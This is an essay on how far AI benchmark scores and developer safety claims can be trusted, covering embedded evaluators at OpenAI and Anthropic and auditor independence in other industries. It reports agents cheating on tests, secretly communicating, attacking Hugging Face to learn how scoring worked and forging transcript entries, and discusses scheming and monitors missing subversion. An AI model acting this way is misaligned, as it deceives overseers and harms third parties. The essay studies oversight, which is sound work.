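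Each argument seems right for a different purpose. A customer deciding whether Astra can do a long task inside OpenAI's products learns more from the Provider Adapter score. A customer comparing Astra with a competitor's model needs the Standard score, unless the competitor's model has also been tested with its own memory features. Even a common harness is not perfectly neutral, because deleting earlier reasoning lowers the performance of a model trained to rely on it more than that of other models.

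OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the 99.9% figure in its opening paragraph. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how that figure then spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI led with the more favourable of its model's two scores, though it did not invent or distort either. Readers could correct for this only because ARC Prize published both.

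### A benchmark owned by a developer

FrontierMath is a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems created by the research organisation Epoch AI and funded by OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It can see the problems and their solutions, except for those in a *holdout*, a set kept back for independent checks. Epoch AI is allowed to publish evaluations of any model.

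Epoch accepts that it did not explain its arrangement with OpenAI clearly enough to the mathematicians who wrote the problems. In a statement quoted in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, it adds that its contract limited what it could say, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. By the time the arrangement became widely known, OpenAI had announced that its o3 model had achieved a record score on FrontierMath.

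These facts show that OpenAI could have gamed the benchmark, but not that it did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the holdout, which was still unfinished.

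A verbal promise not to train on the problems is weak evidence that a developer won't do so. OpenAI had a reason of its own to keep the promise, since a developer needs uncontaminated tests to measure its models' abilities. But even a developer that kept the promise could benefit from access, for example by testing several versions of a model on the problems and releasing the one that scored best.

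A holdout lets an evaluator check for both kinds of advantage. If a model does much better on problems its developer has seen than on equally difficult ones it has not, the score on the seen problems is inflated. But with a small holdout, an evaluator can detect only large differences. Suppose a model with a true success rate of 25% is tested on 250 known problems and 50 hidden ones. Chance alone will often produce a gap of several points, and only a gap of about 13 points or more would be significant at the usual 5% level. A developer could therefore gain five or ten points from its access without the evaluator detecting it.

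The owner of a benchmark may also influence what others learn about it. Epoch's freedom to publish results for any model is therefore an important protection, as is the disclosure of the funding, though late.

### Models that cheat on tests

A score can overstate a model's ability although its developer did nothing to the test and never saw the questions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, has collected examples from evaluations of agents, which can run programs and often search the web:

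- METR saw models rewrite the tests or scoring code, or find the answers used to check their work.
- Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models, caught them looking up benchmark answers online. When it blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%.
- Users of SWE-bench Verified found agents searching a project's stored history for later versions of the code.

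CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's purpose, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have recognised the solution as illegitimate. This definition makes sense for judging a score, since a copied answer is not evidence that the model can solve the problem. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair to models that follow the intent of their instructions.

Such cases can occur without the developer gaming the test. A developer may unintentionally reward shortcuts during training, and the model may then find similar ones in a test. The evaluator also left the loophole open. But a developer that noticed the cheating and published the score anyway would be gaming the test, and outsiders would need the transcripts to find out.

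Besides having broken tasks, SWE-bench Pro let models copy solutions from the projects' histories. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models did this. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the answer in 63% of its successes, according to a software vendor's blog (Hyrax, 2026). When Cursor closed off the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

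If these second-hand figures are right, the model retrieved answers to about 55% of all tasks but lost only 14 points when it could no longer do so. It could apparently pass most of those tasks without looking up the answers, although it may have remembered some from training. The share of answers that a model copies can therefore be much larger than the amount copying adds to its score.

Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic measured cheating more directly by making impossible versions of common benchmarks. A model that doesn't cheat should fail every task, so any pass reveals cheating. According to CAISI's summary, some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. Such tests estimate the chance that a model passes a task it can't do, which evaluators can seldom observe. The estimate may be too high for ordinary tasks,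 however, because a model is less likely to exploit a loophole when it can solve the problem without cheating.

### What developers leave out

Readers could allow for many of these problems if developers described their tests fully. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models, from training data to safety tests. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. This edition was still the newest when Exame covered it in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026).

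The 17-point fall in the average is an unreliable measure of how much more secretive companies became, because Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added new companies. They also had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and companies that prepared their own reports generally scored higher. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, which is harder to explain by new criteria alone. Reduced disclosure is clearest when a company stops publishing something it published before. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

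The index found that companies published many evaluation results, but often with too little detail for anyone to reproduce them, and that only some let outsiders test a model before release. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which readers would have needed to know to interpret scores on SWE-bench Verified.

Unravelling has not happened here, perhaps because overlap is difficult to measure, customers do not ask about it, or every company expects its results to be embarrassing. Wan and colleagues suggest a more general reason, which is that companies may want to avoid the bottom of the index but gain little from reaching the top. This could explain why Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle.

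Smaller studies have found that technical details are much easier to find than safety results. In a sample of 100 *model cards*, the documents that accompany models on Hugging Face, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% covered the model's design, performance measures and computing requirements. Many mentioned safety tests and limitations, but few described them in depth. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) adds that safety sections often warn that a model may produce harmful content without saying how anyone tested the model or when its safeguards fail. A developer can give such a warning without testing the model, so the warning is weak evidence of how the model behaves.

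A missing result is ambiguous too. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) searched public documents on 14 popular image and video generators for tests related to child sexual abuse material. Only the cards for OpenAI's Sora models had sections devoted to the subject, and several widely used generators had no card. The paper warns that a company may have safeguards it does not document. It may also have none, or have tested them and disliked the results.

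Requiring developers to report the missing details would help, but a complete report can still describe a poor test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a standard format that shows which details of an evaluation are missing, and warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of quality. A developer could fill in every field for SWE-bench Pro without fixing any of its broken tasks.

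## Case reports from evaluators working inside AI companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can see much of what developers leave out of their published reports. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders read internal records and question staff. The resulting reports deal with real systems rather than faults that researchers planted. But there are only a few such reports, and in each case the developer chose the evaluators and what they could see, so the reports cannot show how common such problems are.

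### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each task requires an agent to break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a string of characters, called a flag, as proof. Hundreds of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three outside researchers learned about the attack. The researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

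On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the benchmark itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI proposed the last question and set the dates to be covered, 26 June to 13 July. It could redact anything in the report that was not already public, except a general description of the terms. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis.

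The visit was supposed to last two days. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Such a sample would tend to overstate how many agents joined the attack. After the researchers questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data, it invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used a shared message board. The two sets together contained about 1,300 different transcripts.

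To check whether agents were missing from this set, the researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched their transcripts for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. Even if they traced all 100 messages, a sample that size could not rule out that about 3% of the board's messages came from agents they had never seen. Still, nobody outside the company could have run this check.

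### What the researchers established

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared software repository and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and at most a few per cent of them joined. Among the agents that used the board, 58% joined, and among the 533 already using it when the attack began, over 90% did. The last figure is the best guide to how readily these agents took part once others had invited them. The low overall share does not show that the other agents would have refused, because most of them never found the board.

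None of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. Agents usually looked for a way to cheat because their task was impossible, as perhaps 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are. The agents also influenced each other, so the 700 attackers amount to far fewer than 700 independent observations.

The researchers could also examine the agents' motives, because they had the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed that the benchmark's scoring program would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained improperly, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

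The agents treated the scoring program as a threat and tampered with the evidence because of it. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain faked entries in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests of the method, but a skilful forgery would be harder to find. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, but an evaluator who fully believed that would still have to consider whether the AI system had altered them.

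Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than the three researchers could read in six days, so they relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and in one case it didn't make clear that an agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but could not rule it out. The counts of messages and agents therefore deserve more confidence than the accounts of what particular agents were thinking.

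### What the terms left open

About 95% of the attackers were instances of an unreleased research model. The researchers could not run it, and OpenAI said its own staff could not either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could repeat the situation with one detail changed. For example, giving the model tasks it could solve might have shown whether the impossible tasks caused the attacks.

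The agreed scope excluded how training might have caused the agents' behaviour. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers on a message board, but the visitors could not pursue this. They also could not examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, although OpenAI had said publicly that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May. The agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, so it fell outside the agreed dates.

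Customers might most want to know whether the models on sale would do the same. Some instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, joined the attack, but OpenAI had turned off its filters against hacking for the test. METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was also out of scope.

OpenAI's redactions seem to have weakened the report less than these limits did. OpenAI withheld some details of how the research model was trained and used, and it allowed METR to publish only 30 of the more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning in METR's private report. METR paraphrased the rest and stated that it had noted in the report any other redaction that was important to its conclusions.

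The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks a full inquiry needs. Investigators would have to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without parts of that data to see if the behaviour disappeared. On an online forum, a reader of the *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had taken credit for an independent investigation after imposing very restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash.

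### The terms offered since

By the autumn both companies had agreed to longer visits. The table compares the July terms with those that Anthropic gave METR in October and those that OpenAI gave Apollo Research in November. Reuters and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe the October terms. Mowshowitz's commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the November terms from OpenAI's and Apollo Research's announcements.

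| | METR at OpenAI, summer | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Three people for six days | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Transcripts, message board, conversations with nine researchers | Office, company hardware and internal systems, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
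| Exclusions | The main model, direct use of internal systems, anything beyond the seven questions | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Models and records outside the agreed selection |
| Redaction | Any non-public information except the general terms | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
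| Publication | One public report, subject to redaction | No veto over findings on risks, incidents or practices | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say |
| Reporting a refusal | METR could state whether important information was missing | METR can say publicly that redactions go too far | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals weaken its conclusions |

METR's biggest gain at Anthropic was the freedom to look around. In July, it had to ask OpenAI for each new set of data, so it needed to know what to ask for. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on risk, according to Clubic. Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though it will sometimes share this after an internal review. The METR team is not allowed to share what it learns even with METR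 colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

These terms do not apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. Reuters describes three tiers of access, of which METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, has the lowest and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic can therefore block a report on one of the most serious risks while truthfully saying that it cannot veto METR. If SecureBio published nothing, readers would not know whether it had nothing to report or Anthropic had refused permission.

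Under an unusual rule in OpenAI's terms for Apollo, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in interviews unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal. Readers would then know that a statement existed and that the company would not attest to it, which is the first condition for unravelling. But OpenAI could decline either to protect a trade secret or to hide something embarrassing, and readers could not tell which. An attestation should be stronger evidence than an employee's remark, because OpenAI would find it harder to disown.

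OpenAI also engaged METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of *reinforcement learning*, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. It can set its own priorities, but only within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Mowshowitz welcomes all this because OpenAI did it voluntarily, but argues that it falls short of what the company promised. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. In its November announcement, OpenAI cited its commitments under the voluntary White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The assessors have access to a selection of materials for four months, which is clearly less than an employee has, and OpenAI can often choose which employees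 they interview. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may still do what Altman promised.

### A verdict without its evidence

Even when evaluators have very good access, readers may not see the evidence. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of the improvement was due to AI doing research. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some 15 interviews and saw internal data on unreleased models. METR warns in the first paragraph of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

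METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives some of the numbers behind this estimate. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, the rate is estimated at 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4.

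METR offers two explanations for the last result. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first would make the acceleration look larger than it was. METR also guesses that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this figure is substantially uncertain. Anthropic largely withheld the internal evidence an outsider would want in order to judge it.

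Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that publishing what drives the speedup would be commercially harmful and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. He added that METR had been free to reach its own conclusions and that many of them matched his.

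This is a reasonable defence, but a developer with something to hide could offer it too. Suppose a developer would redact the key evidence 80% of the time if it were embarrassing, and 60% of the time if it were merely useful to competitors. The redaction would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3 in favour of the evidence being embarrassing, so readers could conclude little from it either way.

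Readers know how much evidence is missing because METR had the right to tell them. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also disclosed disagreements within its own team. A report that discloses its gaps is much more useful than one that omits the same evidence without saying so. Even so, most readers have to take METR's word for the conclusion, so its value to them depends on METR's competence and independence.

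### Disagreements about Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are easier to assess, because readers can compare the reviews with the reports. The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's claim that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging human work in ways that led to catastrophe. Anthropic showed METR redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what the public would see with what the company had written. However, METR took many of Anthropic's factual answers on trust, and thought the same methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

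A year later, METR publicly disagreed with part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

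The public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The private version described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

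Anthropic's public statement was not false, because it matched the company's best guess. It resembles the promise of at least six apples made by the seller in Grossman's model. A fully sceptical reader would have reasoned that a developer with an estimate of 1.3 would have said so, and that "not yet 2" probably meant nearly 2. Few readers are that sceptical, and METR could correct the impression only because it had read the private version.

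Ajeya Cotra went further than METR's review. She had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, but she commented on this review as a reader of her colleagues' work. Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its scaling policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against that policy. The dispute is partly about how to interpret the threshold, which more data may not settle.

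### Apollo Research's four claims

METR began its summer investigation after the damage had occurred. Tests of a finished model can miss *scheming*, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, so Apollo Research proposes assessing the whole training run. Evaluators would look at earlier versions of the model, its attempts at training tasks, the behaviour that earned rewards, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

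The last item is especially hard to learn from outside the company. OpenAI's experience with o3 showed that training can remove the signs of deception without removing the behaviour, so evaluators may need the records to learn that there was ever a problem.

At OpenAI, Apollo's team is testing four specific claims, which Mowshowitz reproduces:

- Training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions.
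- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI's staff used them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI's monitoring could detect it.

Evaluators can see what evidence would count against a claim in this form. One clear example from internal use would refute the third claim, whereas no single incident could refute a statement that OpenAI takes the problem seriously. Apollo has also committed to publishing its methods and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.

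The claims are more convincing together than separately. Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence for the second claim but matters less for the third, which concerns real work. The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitoring has a one-in-two chance of catching each attempt at subversion, three attempts would all go unnoticed about one time in eight. If it has a one-in-ten chance, all three would go unnoticed 73% of the time, so finding no attempts would be weak evidence that there were none. Evaluators therefore need to measure how well the monitoring works, for example by having a model make harmless attempts and counting how many are caught.

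Even four confirmed claims would apply only to the models and training records Apollo had seen. In its terms, OpenAI promises "selected" ones. An unfavourable result would be informative however the material was selected, but readers would need to know who selected it, and from how much, before relying on a favourable result.

### When staff talk to evaluators

Evaluators need employees to explain what internal records mean and to mention records the evaluators didn't know to request. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 1 October that it had dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.

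The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his account. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that developers were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said he was told he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied.

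OpenAI gave a different account in a statement printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found that all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the breach went beyond what they had described in public. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

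An outsider cannot tell from these statements who is right, because a company might say what OpenAI said whether it had discovered a serious leak or was looking for an excuse. The three researchers also wrote to OpenAI's leadership, asking it to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning and support open discussion with outside researchers. OpenAI agreed with all of this, but Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it.

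OpenAI's later conduct is better evidence of whether it would pull back from METR. Korbak and Balesni had both feared that it would use the dismissals as a reason to do so, but six weeks later it named METR as one of its four assessors. We can infer little from this about why OpenAI dismissed them.

The effect on other employees may be the same whichever account is true. They know that a colleague who worked closely with METR lost his job, and they have no public explanation of what he did wrong. Cautious employees would say less to evaluators, even about permitted topics, and evaluators could not easily notice. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to spell out how staff may work with outside safety organisations. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, which would help only if employees trusted that the interviews were private.

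### Deeper access and dependence on the host

With deeper access, METR got a fuller set of transcripts by questioning the first set, and found a private estimate that the public version had described less plainly. But deeper access also makes an evaluator more dependent on the company's goodwill.

In its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR says that it depends on good relationships with companies and did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. It says these considerations affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. Refusing payment does not remove this pressure, since a developer can still withdraw access.

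A rough calculation suggests how much dependence it would take to cancel the benefit of access. Suppose an evaluator inside a company finds 80% of serious faults and one outside finds 30%. If the inside evaluator withholds a quarter of its findings to please the company, it still reports 60% of the faults. It would have to withhold more than five-eighths of its findings to report fewer faults than the outside evaluator.

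Readers can still be misled if they don't know about the suppression. If neither evaluator raises false alarms and a system is equally likely to be sound or faulty, a clean report from a fully independent insider would raise confidence that the system is sound to 83%. If the insider drops a quarter of its findings, that confidence should be only 71%, which is still higher than the 59% that a clean report from the outsider would justify. The public can't directly measure how many findings an evaluator has dropped, so it has to use the visible terms on redaction and publication as a guide.

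Some evaluators have commercial ties as well. Anthropic is working with Accenture, a consultancy that helps companies and governments adopt AI. Accenture gains when clients trust AI systems, which gives it a reason not to alarm them. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports Anthropic's view that Accenture's consulting experience is an advantage, because it knows how businesses use AI. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in expanding this kind of work. Accenture is free to evaluate other developers, so it does not depend on Anthropic alone, but a reputation for harsh verdicts would put its future business at risk.

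Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. All embedded evaluators will find it difficult to meet the second condition in full, because they work on the host's computers and with its permission. Apollo Research bars staff with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and refuses work that would lead to its findings being misrepresented. Such rules address personal conflicts of interest more easily than an evaluation organisation's need for the company to invite it back.

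Access also creates a security risk for the developer. In August, METR disclosed two notable security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though nothing suggests that they obtained a developer's secrets. Still, every outside organisation with employee-level access is another target for attackers, which gives developers a legitimate reason for some of their exclusions.

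METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that it has not grown too close to the company. An evaluator that only wanted to please would not have opened its report by saying that most of the key evidence was missing. But disagreeing may have been easier for METR than it seems. Anthropic's chief executive had already warned in September that AI was speeding up AI research, and a report of rapid progress is not obviously bad news for a company about to sell shares to the public. Finding a fault that should delay a profitable release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

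## Who appoints and pays the auditor

METR and Apollo Research can work inside AI companies only while those companies want them there. Too few evaluators have worked this way for anyone to measure how much that dependence affects what they report. Economists have measured such effects in other industries. The best evidence comes from India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors at randomly selected factories, then checked the auditors' readings.

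### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured air and water pollution on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

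Low audit prices suggested that the safeguards were not working. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Factories and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four features:

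- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

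Late in the second year, the colleges also checked some plants that still chose their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants kept particles in their smoke within the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously low. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range.

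Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so some plants may have cleaned up for the day, which could explain part of the difference. But it would be hard for so many plants to measure just under the limit, and auditors who charged less than the samples cost probably did not take them all.

The table converts the results for all pollutants into likelihood ratios. It assumes that auditors never reported a breach where there was none. If they sometimes did, both ratios would be lower.

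| | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Breaches that auditors reported as compliance | 65% | 14% |
| Likelihood ratio of a report of compliance | 1.5 | 7 |
| Belief that the reading is within the limit after such a report | 66% | 92% |

Under the old system, a report of compliance was barely evidence of compliance. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but roughly one reading in twenty was still false.

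Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was lower at the plants under the new system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, by J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The size of the reduction is less certain than the change in reporting because a few extremely dirty plants account for part of the reduction.

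Only the dirtiest plants responded to accurate reports, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. When a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and accuracy bonuses. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each one alone. They also doubted that some would work alone:

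- Higher pay without repeat checks would let auditors keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.
- Repeat checks would be a weak deterrent if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still win business.
- Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

The evidence about two parts of the new system, the bonuses and the checks, is weaker. Reported pollution had been falling at plants in the new system, then jumped when the bonuses began. This suggests that the bonuses made reports more accurate, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors whom the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised they could be checked there too.

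In 2015 Gujarat adopted a version of the reform statewide. According to J-PAL, software assigns auditors at random, so neither plants nor officials can choose them. Plants again pay for the audit, but the cost is fixed, so they cannot use the payment to reward a lenient auditor. The original experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effects might fade if, for example, the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

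### Credit ratings and diesel cars

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The company issuing the debt often pays for its own rating, which gives the rating agency a reason to be generous. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake.

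This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because nobody assigned companies or payment methods at random, and the agencies may have differed in other ways. A second study from 2011, by Griffin and Tang, avoided differences between agencies by comparing two teams within one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings of complex debt was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades.

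Reforms in finance have mostly let issuers and audited companies keep choosing who rates or audits them. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies, but it did not require companies to change auditors periodically. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to upfront payment. An issuer could then no longer withhold the fee because of a bad rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the audited party directly hired the auditor in every audit market they knew of.

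Independent auditors could have missed the excess emissions from Volkswagen's diesel cars. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment and found that two Volkswagen models emitted far more nitrogen oxides than the law allowed, although both had passed the official laboratory tests. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed its cars to detect laboratory tests and run their emission controls fully only during those tests.

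An honest technician chosen by lottery would have passed those cars, and repeating the test in the same laboratory would have given the same result. The researchers exposed the problem by measuring the same gases under different conditions. An AI system that recognises when it is being tested can also give falsely reassuring results, even if nobody programmed it to. The nearest equivalent to a road test is monitoring the system in real use, but the developer usually holds the records of that use.

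### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. But the feature they changed is also present in AI evaluation, where the developer usually chooses the evaluator and can decide not to invite it back. In Gujarat, certificates, rotation and the threat of being struck off existed on paper while most breaches went unreported, so there is little evidence to support an AI law that relies only on such safeguards.

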